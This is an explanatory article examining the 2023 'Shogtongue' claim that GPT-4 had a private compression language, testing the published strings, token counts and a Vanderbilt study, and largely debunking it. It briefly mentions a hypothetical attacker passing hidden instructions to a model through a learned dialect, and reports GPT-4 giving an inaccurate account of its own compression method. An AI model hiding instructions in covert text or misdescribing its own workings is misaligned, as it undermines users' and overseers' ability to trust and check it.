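# Shogtongue: the April 2023 claim that GPT-4 invented its own compression language

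## The claim and the posts that made it

Shogtongue, or shoggoth tongue, is a name that circulated on Twitter in April 2023 for an unusual kind of text that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, released about three weeks earlier, and most people used it through the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Users found that if they asked it to compress a passage "for yourself", it would write a short string of clipped words, symbols and emoji. They could then paste the string into a new chat, ask for the original and get back something that resembled it, sometimes closely.

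Several of these users took the trick as evidence that GPT-4 had its own language, which humans could not read, and could use it to compress a text heavily and restore it later without loss. Greg Fodor, who posts as @gfodor, named the language Shogtongue.

### Tokens, context windows and sessions

The space a text takes up in a language model is measured in tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these units before the model runs, and the model reads and writes only tokens. A common word is often one token, while an emoji or an odd abbreviation may take several, so a shortened text can have fewer characters but more tokens. In a comment on *Readability is mostly a waste of characters*, a 2023 post about trimming prompts, one reader ran a twelve-word English sentence without spaces through OpenAI's tokenizer and counted 17 tokens. The same sentence with spaces took 13.

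A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, called its context window. The user's messages and the model's replies both count towards this limit. Windows were small in 2023. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT started out with 4,096 tokens, according to a blog post for programmers by Microsoft (2023). The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a chat program creates the appearance of memory by resending the whole conversation with every new message, until the conversation outgrows the window.

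One such chat is a session. Within a session the model has access to the earlier messages, but a new session starts without them. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a remark that Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog that April, compared text in a message to the notes a student may take into an exam. If someone has GPT-4 compress a paragraph and then asks for it back in the same session, the original is still available and the model can copy it. A test of compression therefore needs a new session, where the model has to work from the compressed string.

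Lossless compression, the kind used in .zip files, restores the original exactly, while lossy compression restores something close to it. Which one a person needs depends on the text. One wrong character can stop a program from running, but few readers would notice a changed adjective in a short story. The people who posted about Shogtongue switched between these two standards, sometimes within a single prompt.

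### The posts in order

Victor Taelin probably made the first of these posts. He gave GPT-4 a paragraph about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and asked for a version that would fit in a tweet and that GPT-4 could later expand. The answer began `LmbC_untyped/typed.TypLmbC:funcs_appl` and continued in the same style, with emoji mixed in. In a separate session, Taelin asked GPT-4 to reconstruct the text, and he posted screenshots of both sessions. He later called the prompt silly and told people to stop hyping it.

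None of the press accounts reproduces Taelin's tweet or gives its date. The evidence that he was first comes mainly from Pirate Wires (2023), an online publication that wrote about the prompts on 5 April. Its article originally credited Fodor, but an update named Taelin as "probably the first" to notice the effect, and the corrected text describes his work as the inspiration for Fodor's prompts. If that is right, Taelin posted his tweet no later than 5 April.

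Fodor supplied the name and much of the mystery. On 4 April, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Just Invented Its Own Language*, he posted a string of characters and asked people not to enter it into GPT-4. Those who did so anyway got a short story in the manner of H. P. Lovecraft, in which rebels fight shape-shifting monsters, the shoggoths. What appears to be the same string stands in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT made up its own language to expand its memory*:

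`2Pstory@shoggothNW$RCT_magicspell=#keyRelease^1stHuman*PLNs_Freed`

Neither outlet gives a longer text that GPT-4 had compressed into this string. Readers could see that the string prompted a story, but they had no original to compare the story with.

The next day someone asked Fodor what to call the new language, and he replied "Shogtongue". The name was a play on the shoggoth, already a familiar image for language models on Twitter. Albert reported in *How OpenAI took the fun out of GPT-4*, an issue of his newsletter about prompts, that people were also trying out "Shoggonese".

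Fodor was less interested in saving space than in the language itself. In a tweet that Pirate Wires quoted, he wrote that compression makes it possible "to tease out domain-specific languages/dialects the model can speak", and that there were many shogtongues. He told the publication in a direct message that the language attracted him because he could change one token in such a string and get a very different output. He compared these tokens to basis vectors, the small set of vectors in linear algebra from which one can build every other vector in a space. He thought people could reverse engineer the language and the model could teach it to them. The article also described a hypothetical attacker who learns a dialect and passes hidden instructions to GPT through people who do not know it.

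All this was conjecture. The article contains no vocabulary or grammar for the supposed language, and no test of whether a symbol kept its meaning from one session to the next.

Mckay Wrigley made a much more definite claim, also on 5 April. He wrote in a tweet, which Albert reproduced, that GPT-4 "has its own compression language". Wrigley had generated a React component (a building block for a web page, written with the React library) that was 70 lines and 794 tokens long. He reported that GPT-4 cut it to 368 tokens (46% of the original) and then deciphered the result "with 100% accuracy in a *new* chat with zero context".

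Of the claims that the press and newsletters repeated, only Wrigley's includes token counts for both the original and the compressed string. It covers one component, and the tweet doesn't define "accuracy". The term could mean that the model reproduced the code character for character, or only that the new code did the same job when run, which would be a good but weaker result. Albert was enthusiastic and thought the method could make the model cheaper to use if others could reproduce the result consistently. He added that establishing whether a "universal" GPT-4 language existed at all would take much more work.

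On 10 April the writer Jeremy Nguyen presented Shogtongue as a way around ChatGPT's short memory. He wrote that ChatGPT forgets details once a chat passes roughly 8,000 words, but that Shogtongue "lets you extend conversations by 5-10x easily". The user has a long conversation, asks GPT-4 to compress all of it, copies the result into a new chat and carries on. In a later tweet in the thread, which Tom's Guide reproduced in *ChatGPT made its own 'Shogtongue' language to blow past the word limit*, Nguyen called the compressed text GPT-4's "own weird language" and wondered where the model had learned it.

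The press copies of the thread contain no token counts to support the figure of 5 to 10. The baseline was also uncertain, since TechRadar's *ChatGPT made its own language to extend conversations, and it's getting freaky* noted other reports that put GPT-4's limit at about 25,000 words. Nguyen did warn that GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, could not read the strings, and that "GPT-4 via API struggles". The API is the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. The second warning is hard to reconcile with the idea of a language native to GPT-4, because the API nominally gives access to the same model.

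Six days after Fodor posted his string, Tom's Guide credited Nguyen with discovering the trick.

### What the prompts asked for

Taelin's and Fodor's prompts are so alike that one almost certainly descends from the other. Both specify a text that fits in a tweet, and both contain the sentence "This is for yourself" and the odd phrase "Abuse of language mixing, abbreviations, symbols". In Taelin's prompt, "abuse of" is an instruction meaning something like "make heavy use of". In Fodor's, "abuse" is a noun, and the abuse is "permissible". Fodor's wording looks like an edited version of Taelin's, which fits the correction in Pirate Wires. This is weak evidence, however, because Taelin had lost his original prompts and published a reconstruction, with which he got the effect again.

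Nguyen's prompt shares the idea but little of the wording. The main differences between the three are these:

| | Taelin | Fodor | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a paragraph | any text, including a prompt | a whole conversation |
| Target length | a tweet | a tweet, "ideally" | "the minimum number of tokens" |
| What has to survive | "ALL the information to fully reconstruct it" | "the intention of the human who wrote text" | everything: the compression should be "lossless" |
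| Readability for humans | "Do not make it human readable" | "does not need to be human readable or understandable" | not required |
| What the user tells GPT-4 in the new chat | the string uses "your own abbreviations" | the string is "in your own language" | the string is a compressed history of an earlier chat |

Taelin wanted to recover the original paragraph. Fodor asked for a string that would preserve the writer's intention and "yield near-identical results as the original text" in a new session. If the original is a prompt asking for a story about shoggoths, a string that leads GPT-4 to write much the same story does what Fodor asked, even if no sentence of the original prompt can be recovered from it. Success with Fodor's prompt is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 can meet Taelin's standard, let alone Wrigley's "100% accuracy".

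The target length also matters because Twitter counts characters, while GPT-4's context window is measured in tokens. A request for something tweet-sized favours emoji and clipped words because they take up little room on the screen, but they can use extra tokens. Nguyen was the one who asked for as few tokens as possible.

In his reconstruction prompt, Taelin mentioned only abbreviations. Fodor, however, told GPT-4 in the decompression prompt that it "should be able to decompress" the text "because it's in your language". Since Fodor supplied that premise, GPT-4 going along with it doesn't confirm that the language existed. Similarly, the word "lossless" in Nguyen's prompt is an instruction to GPT-4, not a measurement of its output.

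Pirate Wires reported that GPT tended to return the user's exact text when it decompressed the string in the same session that had produced it. For a different session or a different user, the article said there would be "some trial and error" and recommended Fodor's longer decompression prompt. Much of the later coverage dropped this distinction. Perfect results thus came most reliably when the original text was still in the model's context.

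### Four claims in one

Together, the posts contain four claims, and each needs a separate test. For example, ordinary abbreviations could save tokens without being a language, and a private code might restore a text exactly but still use more tokens than the original.

- The string belongs to a language of GPT-4's own. Wrigley and Nguyen wrote as if this were plain, and Fodor went further with his many dialects. A language needs signs that keep their meaning from one session to the next, since otherwise there would be nothing for people to reverse engineer or for the model to teach.

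- Humans cannot read it. Albert announced the news to his subscribers as a language "that humans can't read". The prompts ask for unreadable text or at least permit it, but whether GPT-4 produced any is a question about the strings, which anyone can inspect.

- A new session restores the original exactly. Wrigley claimed this for his component. To check such a claim, one needs the original, the string and the reconstruction side by side, with proof that the reconstruction came from a separate session.

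- The string saves tokens. Wrigley gave two counts and Nguyen a multiple. A full account would also include the tokens that GPT-4 spends on compressing the text in the first place. For that reason the post *Readability is mostly a waste of characters*, which otherwise allowed that the technique might save a lot, recommended it only for prompts that people mean to use again and again.

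## What the published examples show when checked

Victor Taelin's tweet probably started the excitement, but he wasn't excited himself. In notes published with his reconstructed prompts, he wrote that the compressed version of his paragraph "is actually longer", because emoji and abbreviations use more tokens than common words. He thought that plain, well-designed summaries should be the best way to fit a large document into the context window. He also wrote that there was "no alien language or AI ghost" and that GPT-4 was just trying to make abbreviations.

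He did see some promise in a simpler technique, the lookup table. The user and the model agree at the start that a one-token word stands for a long phrase, and both use that word from then on. Because the chat program resends the whole conversation at each turn, the total number of tokens to process grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, and shortening a phrase early saves tokens at every later turn.

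### Reading Taelin's string

The paragraph Taelin gave GPT-4 has six sentences about typed and untyped lambda calculus. In the typed kind, every piece of data has a type, such as number or text, and a function accepts only input of the right type, a restriction the untyped kind lacks. A reader who guesses that `LmbC` means lambda calculus and `Typ` means typed can read most of the string from left to right, in the order of the original sentences. Taelin published no key, so the readings below are an interpretation.

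| Piece of the string | Likely reading | What the original adds |
|---|---|---|
| `LmbC_untyped/typed` | Lambda calculus: untyped or typed | nothing of substance |
| `TypLmbC:funcs_appl✅if input"type"👌` | Typed lambda calculus: functions apply if the input's "type" is fine | "*only* if" |
| `Typ<untyp(🎯)=exprss🔽` | Typed is less than untyped (the target): it expresses less | the untyped calculus is the main subject of the article |
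| `TypLmbC:prov➕` | Typed lambda calculus: more proofs | the contrast with the sentence before |
| `SmplTypLmbC:⏹️eval_strat_term` | Simply typed lambda calculus: evaluation strategies stop, or terminate | this is a theorem, and it holds for every strategy and every term |
| `💡untypLmb-term:may_not_term` | Untyped lambda terms may not terminate | "whereas" |
| `🔍variousTypLmbC:do➕(untyp),💪thrm_provs` | Various typed lambda calculi: do more (like untyped), strong theorem proofs | people wanted the one "without giving up on" the other |

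Taelin told GPT-4 not to make the text readable for humans, but its output resembles the notes a computer science student might take in a lecture. `funcs` and `eval` are common programming abbreviations, and the flexed arm for "strong" is easy to guess. Someone who has never heard of lambda calculus will struggle with the string, but would struggle with the original too. Only three of the emoji are obscure. The target probably stands for the article's main subject, which is hard to guess without the original, and the light bulb and magnifying glass may be decoration.

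The string also loses some of the original's meaning. "If" and "only if" mean different things in logic, and the second piece has the wrong one. The fifth piece drops the word "every", which occurs twice in the original and makes the statement strong. A model that already knows lambda calculus well can restore these words, as a knowledgeable person could, but it has to get them from that knowledge because they aren't in the string.

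Taelin's remark about length is probably wrong for the string above, and he published no token counts. The original paragraph has about 140 words and more than 800 characters, while the string has fewer than 200 characters. For the string to take more tokens than the paragraph, the tokenizer would have to split it almost into single characters, even if each of the ten emoji took several tokens. His general point is still sound, because a text that looks a quarter as long on the screen can use far more than a quarter of the tokens.

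### Where the missing words came from

Any wording GPT-4 returns that the compressed string doesn't determine must come from somewhere else. In the published examples, the three likely sources are a well-known text the model has memorized, the earlier part of the same session, and the model's usual phrasing.

Taelin's paragraph comes from Wikipedia's *Lambda calculus*, as the clause "which is the primary subject of this article" suggests. In an older saved copy of the article, the first two sentences and the last match Taelin's word for word. The middle is one long sentence, joined by "but on the other hand" and a semicolon, where Taelin's text has three shorter ones. The live article has changed a little more and now calls the typed calculi "strictly weaker". Taelin seems to have copied a version from between the two.

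GPT-4's training data probably included this article, perhaps in several versions and on several websites that copy Wikipedia. A model can reproduce memorised text from a small hint, and Taelin's string is a large one, since it names the topic and follows the order of the sentences. Whether GPT-4 recited the paragraph from memory is unknown. Taelin's notes include the string but not the reconstruction, which was in his screenshots, and they describe no control. He could easily have given GPT-4 only the topic and the paragraph's first few words in a new session and checked how much of the rest it produced. The same doubt applies to the song chorus that Pirate Wires used in its own test.

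Compression can legitimately rely on what the receiver already knows. "Hamlet's soliloquy about being" is a very good compression of some thirty lines for anyone who knows them by heart. But this works only for texts the receiver has memorised, and people who wanted a longer memory for ChatGPT wanted to compress other material, such as their own conversations and documents. Success with a Wikipedia paragraph therefore gives little reason to expect success with last week's meeting notes.

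The second explanation, that the original was still in view, accounts for the most impressive result of all. Another user put the same paragraph to GPT-4 and published the whole conversation. The prompt was an adaptation of Taelin's. It omitted his request for mixed languages, symbols and emoji, and asked for the fewest tokens possible. GPT-4 answered with eleven labels:

`lmbC_untyped/typed, typed_functype, weaker, primSubj, lessExpr, moreProof, simplyTypedLC, evalStratTerm, untypedNTerm, manyTypedLC, strongThrmDesire`

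In the next message the user pasted the labels back and asked for the original text. GPT-4 returned the paragraph word for word.

The labels cannot have contained the full original text. `weaker` doesn't specify which calculus is weaker than which. Nothing in `typed_functype` leads to "capable of accepting the given input's 'type' of data", let alone to the quotation marks around "type". No label corresponds to "On the other hand", "For example" or the bracketed remark about what the untyped calculus can do. `strongThrmDesire` could well mean that people developed typed calculi because they wanted strong theorems, but in the original they wanted to do more without losing the theorems they could already prove.

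A stray space makes it almost certain that GPT-4 copied the text from the user's earlier message. The paragraph that the user pasted there contains the phrase "untyped lambda- terms", with a space after the hyphen that was probably left over from a line break. GPT-4's restoration has the same space in the same place. The space isn't in the label `untypedNTerm` or in the saved Wikipedia copy, which has "lambda-terms", so GPT-4 could only have got it from the user's message, which was still in the context window.

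Later in the conversation, the user asked GPT-4 to explain its method. GPT-4 listed each label with the sentence or clause it stood for and said the method was "tailored specifically for me (GPT-4)", which echoes the prompt's "This is for yourself". The user then asked for a Python function that would apply the same logic to any text. GPT-4 wrote one that replaces six words and phrases with abbreviations and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to the first sentence of the paragraph, it gives `lmbC may be unt or typ.` The function is a lookup table of the kind Taelin recommended, so it could not turn a sentence of more than thirty words into `weaker`, `primSubj` and `lessExpr`. GPT-4's account of its method is therefore poor evidence that it had one, beyond picking out key ideas and shortening them.

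Mckay Wrigley's React component is a different case, because he reported restoring it in a new chat and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised it. But he had generated the component, presumably with GPT-4 or a similar model. If so, the original already consisted of choices that such a model tends to make. React components also share similar import lines and the same overall layout, and every opening tag needs a closing one. GPT-4 could have left much of this out of the compressed string and produced it again by habit. This is an inference, because Albert's account of the tweet includes neither the component nor its reconstruction. A fairer test would use code that a person had written in an unusual style, with odd variable names and perhaps a deliberate mistake. Whether the model restored the mistake or corrected it would show whether it had worked from the string or from habit.

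Habit explains even more with Greg Fodor's string, `2Pstory@shoggothNW$RCT_magicspell=#keyRelease^1stHuman*PLNs_Freed`. A reader can make out "story", "shoggoth", "magic spell", "key", "release", "human" and "freed". These words account for most of the tale that BGR described. "Story" explains its form, and "shoggoth" explains both Lovecraft and the shape-shifting. GPT-4 may have added the rebels itself or inferred them from "freed". The meaning of `2P`, `NW`, `RCT` and `PLNs` is unclear. They may stand for something in an original that Fodor never showed, or for nothing. A plain request for a story about a shoggoth, a magic spell and a key would probably have produced a similar tale.

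### Fewer characters, but how many tokens?

The best published figures on the saving come from a test in which GPT-4 didn't do the compressing. *Readability is mostly a waste of characters* takes a 187-token paragraph, in which the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most fantasy novels are blends of older material, and puts it through three standard steps of language processing. The first removes stopwords, small common words such as "the" and "of". The second, stemming, cuts words down to a root, so that "fantasy" becomes "fantasi" and "genuinely" becomes "genuin". The third removes the spaces and some of the punctuation. The number of characters fell by 46%, from 790 to 428, but the number of tokens fell by only 14%.

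A reader then undid some of these steps and counted again:

| Version of the paragraph | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | – |
| No stopwords, stemmed, no spaces | 160 | 14% |
| The same with the spaces put back | 132 | 29% |
| Only the stopwords removed | 110 | 41% |
| Stopwords and punctuation removed | 87 | 53% |

Putting the spaces back made the text longer in characters but reduced the number of tokens. As the reader pointed out, many tokens already include the space before a word, so a space usually adds no tokens, while the tokenizer has to split a run of letters without spaces into unfamiliar pieces. Stemming has a similar effect because it turns a common word like "fantasy" into an uncommon string like "fantasi". The version with the fewest tokens consists entirely of ordinary English words with normal spacing, and anyone can read it: "Tolkien professor Anglo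 Saxon language culture no secret got inspiration".

Leaving out small words and punctuation cut Alexander's paragraph to 47% of its tokens, close to the 46% that Wrigley reported for GPT-4's compression of his component. The test covers only one paragraph, and code and prose are too different for a close comparison (in code, the punctuation has to stay). Still, a saving of about half is not evidence of a private language.

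In the same test, GPT-4 expanded a shortened text that it had probably not memorized word for word. The author instructed it to interpret the text faithfully and add nothing. In the original, the map of Westeros, the setting of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, is Britain without Scotland and with an upside-down Ireland stuck to the bottom. In all three published expansions, GPT-4 turned Britain upside down instead. The shortened text omits the words "with an", which makes it unclear which island is upside down. When expanding the 87-token version, GPT-4 also wrote that Tolkien "made no secret of" his inspiration, though Alexander meant only that it was obvious, and ended the paragraph with a "unique and flavorful dish" that was not in the original.

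The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had described this behaviour two months before the Shogtongue posts. In Willison's (2023) summary of his comparison, ChatGPT discards detail, as the JPEG image format does, and fills the gaps with grammatically correct interpolation. The result reads so smoothly that the reader has to compare it with the original to find the mistakes. A person who used Shogtongue to continue a long chat would rarely do that, since the purpose was to avoid keeping the original.

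### Fodor's dialects

Fodor could accept nearly all of this, because lossless restoration was never his main interest. He based his argument for dialects on what he called "high *conceptual leverage* per token", meaning that changing one token can greatly change the output.

Small changes to these strings probably do have large effects, but brevity is enough to explain this, because each word matters more when a message has fewer of them. Replacing `shoggoth` with "penguin" in Fodor's string would presumably change the whole story, but so would the same replacement in a plain request for a story about a shoggoth. Deleting `not` from `may_not_term` reverses the claim about untyped terms, as it would in a telegram. To support the idea of a dialect, Fodor would have needed a symbol that had the same effect in many different strings, where that effect couldn't be predicted from the symbol's ordinary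 meaning.

The two strings for the lambda calculus paragraph allow a rough check, since the same model wrote both from the same text. They mostly share abbreviations that two students would both use, such as `thrm` for theorem and some form of `eval` and `strat` for evaluation strategy. They differ where the choice was more open. One uses a target emoji for the article's main subject and a flexed arm emoji for "strong", while the other uses `primSubj` and the plain English word. The emoji appear only in the string whose prompt asked for them, so they look like a response to Taelin's prompt rather than part of GPT-4's vocabulary.

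Fodor said there were many dialects, so he might reply that these are two of them. But the strings aren't even internally consistent. Lambda calculus is `lmbC` at the start of the eleven labels and `LC` further on. In Taelin's string, `term` means a term and then, two words later, "terminate". If a dialect changes in the middle of a line, there is very little to reverse engineer. Two strings from slightly different prompts can't rule out that GPT-4 responds unexpectedly to some unusual symbol. Fodor's idea may have been worth a proper experiment, but the published strings don't support it.

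### Does the trick need self-awareness?

Someone on the online forum LessWrong drew a different conclusion from the posts, in a question titled *Does GPT-4's ability to compress text in a way that it can actually decompress indicate self-awareness?* They reasoned that if GPT-4 had no information about what it can and can't do, it should only imitate compression when asked to compress a text for its own use, for example by removing the vowels and spaces. It could then "decompress" the result in the same session by repeating what it had been told, but it should fail in a new session. GPT-4 also couldn't have learned a pseudo-language for language models from its training data, because none had ever existed. They concluded that if it still invented one that worked at the first attempt, it must have had some grasp of its own abilities.

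One reply said that GPT-4 has some self-awareness, since it refers to itself "as a language model". The questioner was rightly unconvinced. GPT-4 will also begin "As an Oxford professor" if told to answer as one, so the phrase reflects its instructions and training. Another reply identified the claim's weak point, which is that the trick was "by no means" original. People leave out letters in chats and did so in telegrams, and many writing systems have omitted vowels or spaces.

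The decoded strings `LmbC`, `exprss` and `manyTypedLC` may be new as exact sequences of characters, but the ways of forming them are old, and the training data must have been full of lecture notes, text messages and variable names made in the same ways. A model can learn from these both to write shorthand and to read it. It needs no information about itself to do either, just as a person needs no self-knowledge to write a note that a colleague can read. The prediction that a model without a self-model would fail in a new session therefore doesn't hold, because it assumes that the model couldn't read an imitation of the human shorthand it has learned to read.

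Jeremy Nguyen warned that GPT-3.5 couldn't read the strings, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 wrote something only GPT-4 could understand. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model in general and might have done badly with any dense notes, including a person's. A better test would be to give the strings to an equally capable model from another company, or to a human expert. If they expanded the strings about as well as GPT-4 did, GPT-4's success would have nothing to do with knowledge of itself.

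## Repeat tests and the measured experiment

After the first posts, other people tried the trick on their own texts. Few published both the compressed string and the reconstruction, so readers cannot check most of these results.

### A song, some books and AutoGPT

Pirate Wires tested compression on the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". When the writer compressed only the chorus, GPT restored it exactly every time, in several sessions and for several other people who tried it. When he compressed the whole song, GPT restored it only approximately. He concluded that shorter texts carry over more reliably between sessions, but called this anecdotal.

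The separate sessions rule out copying, but GPT could have recited the chorus from memory, since it is widely quoted online. Adding the verses made the text both longer and less familiar, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference. The chorus of an unreleased song would have been a better choice.

Users of AutoGPT tried the trick for a practical purpose. AutoGPT was an open-source program that sent GPT-4 one request after another to work through a long task with little human help. One user was planning his own modified copy of the program in a long chat with GPT-4, and he asked it to compress the conversation as he neared the token limit. Like Jeremy Nguyen, he asked for a "lossless" result in the minimum number of tokens. GPT-4 returned one line with nine topic labels, including `3_web_browser`, `6_JSON_confusion` and `8_roadmap`. He reported that a new chat could continue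 the conversation "seamlessly" from this line.

The line can't have contained the conversation. `8_roadmap` shows that the two had discussed a roadmap, but gives none of its steps. The user also introduced the string in plain English, telling the new chat that it had been helping him plan a modified AutoGPT and fix some problems. With that sentence and nine topics, GPT-4 could easily write a plausible next message. He would have had to compare that message with the old chat to find out whether GPT-4 was continuing the same plan, and he admitted that he couldn't rule out a loss of data. He then proposed a format with fixed codes for key points, tasks, goals and their status, which is a way of taking structured notes.

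The replies were mixed. One person compressed a text in one window, reconstructed it in another and estimated the result at "maybe 80% ish", without saying whether this meant words, facts or general resemblance. Another had experimented a lot and found the output too inconsistent. AutoGPT's code has to read the model's responses automatically, so it needed them in JSON, a strict data format, but GPT-4 used JSON only some of the time.

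Someone developing a similar method reported that passages from books on subjects such as business or biology came back 100% correct in a new chat. He gave no examples, and GPT-4 may have already memorised the passages. He added that the method became "iffy" with code, and the user with the nine labels also advised against compressing code. Neither comment is detailed enough to refute Mckay Wrigley's claim of "100% accuracy" for his React component, but they suggest that his result wasn't typical.

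### Ten short stories

In April 2023, five computer scientists at Vanderbilt University reported the one experiment that measured the trick properly. In *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*, Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues tested excerpts from ten published short stories, including Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery" and Raymond Carver's "Cathedral". They first had GPT-4 write the compression prompt, a request for "the smallest possible character representation", which did not have to be readable for humans. They then pasted each compressed string into a separate chat and asked GPT-4 to restore the original. Unlike Victor Taelin and Greg Fodor, they allowed no emoji or other special symbols.

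For comparison, they used Zlib, a standard program for lossless compression. Zlib replaces repeated text with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence and gives common characters shorter codes. It has no built-in model of English, and short excerpts contain little repetition, so a system that models English well should have a large advantage.

Gilbert and colleagues tested two further prompts. One demanded lossless compression, and the other, which they called semantic, asked for the fewest characters that would preserve the meaning. They also ran both on GPT-3.5. The averages were:

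| Method | Bytes removed | Edit distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 82.5% | 0.510 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4, "lossless" prompt | 42.3% | 0.194 | 0.976 |
| GPT-4, "semantic" prompt | 77.2% | 0.556 | 0.936 |
| GPT-3.5, "lossless" prompt | 38.3% | 0.573 | 0.743 |
| GPT-3.5, "semantic" prompt | 76.8% | 0.556 | 0.930 |
| Zlib, fastest setting | 45.3% | 0 | 1 |
| Zlib, strongest setting | 46.9% | 0 | 1 |

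With the basic prompt, GPT-4's strings were about a third as long as Zlib's output, but the text recovered from them was far from the original, with an edit distance of 0.510. Even two unrelated English texts usually score well below 1, because they share many letters and spaces. Gilbert and colleagues attributed the high compression to GPT-4 "discarding key information".

The lossless prompt is the fairest test of what Wrigley and Nguyen claimed. With it, GPT-4 removed fewer bytes than Zlib and, unlike Zlib, made mistakes. If GPT-4 had a powerful lossless language of its own, it should have beaten a program that treats an English story as a row of arbitrary characters. Zlib still isn't a practical alternative, because GPT-4 can't be expected to unpack Zlib's output in a chat.

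The results varied widely between stories. With the lossless prompt, GPT-4 restored four of the ten almost exactly: Lydia Davis's "Break It Down", "Cathedral", Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" and Flannery O'Connor's "A Good Man Is Hard to Find". The average across all ten was 0.194, so the other six must have averaged about 0.32.

Memorised text could explain the four successes, since all of these stories were in print long before GPT-4 and most are widely taught. But fame alone doesn't predict the result, because "The Lottery" is at least as famous and isn't among them. GPT-4 may instead have shortened some excerpts less than others. Gilbert and colleagues ran no control with unpublished text. They repeated the test on nine Wikipedia pages and described the results as similar, without giving figures, but those pages were probably in GPT-4's training data too.

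GPT-3.5 did badly with the lossless prompt. Its "compressed" string for Kristen Roupenian's "Cat Person" was 71% longer than the excerpt, and the reconstruction was its worst. With the semantic prompt, however, it came very close to GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore not the only model that could keep the gist of a story in a short string, although GPT-3.5 was working from its own strings here, not the ones Nguyen said it couldn't read.

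### The case for "semantic compression"

Gilbert and colleagues accepted that GPT-4 was no substitute for lossless compression, but argued that many uses don't need the exact words. "Please send me an email on Monday" and "On Monday, send me an email" differ in most character positions but make the same request. A model that writes a sales pitch from a product document needs the document's selling points but not its phrasing.

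To measure meaning, they used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar content tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows A and B:

cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The basic prompt's average of 0.923 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, and the lossless prompt's 0.976 to about 13 degrees.

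The paper gives no score for two unrelated stories, so it's hard to know how high these scores really are. Even GPT-3.5's failed lossless attempts averaged 0.743. An embedding also reflects a passage's topic much better than its details. If GPT-4 restored "The Lottery" with a different villager drawing the marked slip, the cosine similarity would probably remain high, even though the reconstruction would get the story's most important event wrong.

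Gilbert and colleagues then combined size and meaning in one score, Semantic Reconstruction Effectiveness, by multiplying the compression ratio by the cosine similarity. The basic prompt scores 0.825 × 0.923, or about 0.76. But a method can score well by discarding nearly all of the text. If someone replaced each excerpt with a line 1% as long, and a model expanded that line into a story with a cosine similarity of 0.78, the score would be 0.77, higher than that of any method in the study. A short description of the plot might well be enough to reach that similarity.

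The results don't favour the special semantic prompt either. The paper says it came first on this score "by a considerable margin", but in the paper's table the basic prompt scored 1 (the authors scaled the best result to 1) and the semantic prompt scored 0.949. GPT-3.5 scored 0.937.

The score for exact restoration has a worse problem. When two methods restore a text perfectly, the one that compresses less scores higher. The formula in the later version of the paper is 1 − log(compression ratio) × (1 − edit distance). The compression ratio is the share of bytes removed, which is below 1 for every method here, so its logarithm is negative and a smaller share adds more to the score. Zlib's fastest setting therefore beats its strongest setting in the table, although both are exact and the strongest removes more. GPT-4's apparently respectable 0.945 on this score is weak evidence of how well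 it compresses.

The experiment does not compare GPT-4's strings with ordinary English summaries of the same length, although the paper's introduction mentions summarising as an existing way to fit more into a prompt. Such summaries might preserve the meaning equally well, and a person could read and correct them. Without that comparison, the study shows that GPT-4 can expand a short text into something on the same subject, but gives no reason to write the short text in code.

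A longer version of the paper also shows signs of haste. It gives two different average edit distances for the basic prompt, 0.369 in the text and 0.510 in a table, and two different average cosine similarities, 0.777 and 0.923. Gilbert and colleagues warned that their sample was small and that OpenAI changed its models without notice, so others might not get the same results. The study's most useful finding is the comparison between the lossless prompt and Zlib, which doesn't depend on the new scores.

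### Five times more tokens?

The abstract that Gilbert and colleagues posted online in April 2023 made a much larger promise, a way to use about five times more tokens than the limits of the time allowed. The longer version shows the calculation. It takes GPT-4's limit as 32,000 tokens and the average semantic compression as 80%:

32,000 × 1 / (1 − 0.80) = 160,000

The 80% is a share of bytes, but the limit is in tokens. The calculation works only if a token of compressed text covers as many bytes as a token of ordinary English. In the trimming test from *Readability is mostly a waste of characters*, stemming and removing spaces cut the number of characters per token from 4.2 to 2.7. If GPT-4's strings were similar, an 80% cut in bytes would multiply the capacity by about 3.2, and the lossless prompt would save only about 10% of the tokens. Both figures also leave out the room the model needs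 to expand the text.

The calculation appears at the end of an experiment with code, although the 80% figure comes from the stories. Gilbert and colleagues used one GPT-4 chat to describe six Python functions in English and another to compress the descriptions. They then used further chats to rebuild the functions, once from the full descriptions and once from the compressed ones. They counted four of the six functions rebuilt from compressed descriptions as perfect. In the other two, GPT-4 processed single characters instead of whole strings, but it made the same mistake when working from the full descriptions.

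Three of the four successes are very simple functions. One adds 1 to every value in a list of entries, one returns the number 1 whatever the input, and one adds the word "mutated" to each string. The fourth, which is more substantial, turns a series of dates into cumulative probabilities, but its published code doesn't do what the original does. In the original, the user supplies a date format, such as year-month-day, and the function groups the dates by it. GPT-4 kept this when it worked from the full description. When it worked from the compressed one, it passed the format to `resample`, a command that takes a different kind of code, such as `D` for day, so the function would stop with an error. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether the functions were equivalent, but running this one on the original input would have exposed the problem.

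A further test came closer to Nguyen's plan of carrying a conversation from chat to chat. GPT-4 received compressed instructions and compressed data, and had to expand both, do one step of a task, compress the result and pass it on to a new chat. The tasks were to build a short story sentence by sentence and a list of the digits from 0 to 9. GPT-4 did poorly at both. The longer version reports no results for two of its research questions, how errors grow over several rounds and how well a model answers questions about compressed text.

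A later, shorter version of the paper leaves out the code experiment and the figure of five. The only benefit stated in its abstract is "a path to leverage more tokens than current limits allow".

### Later measurements

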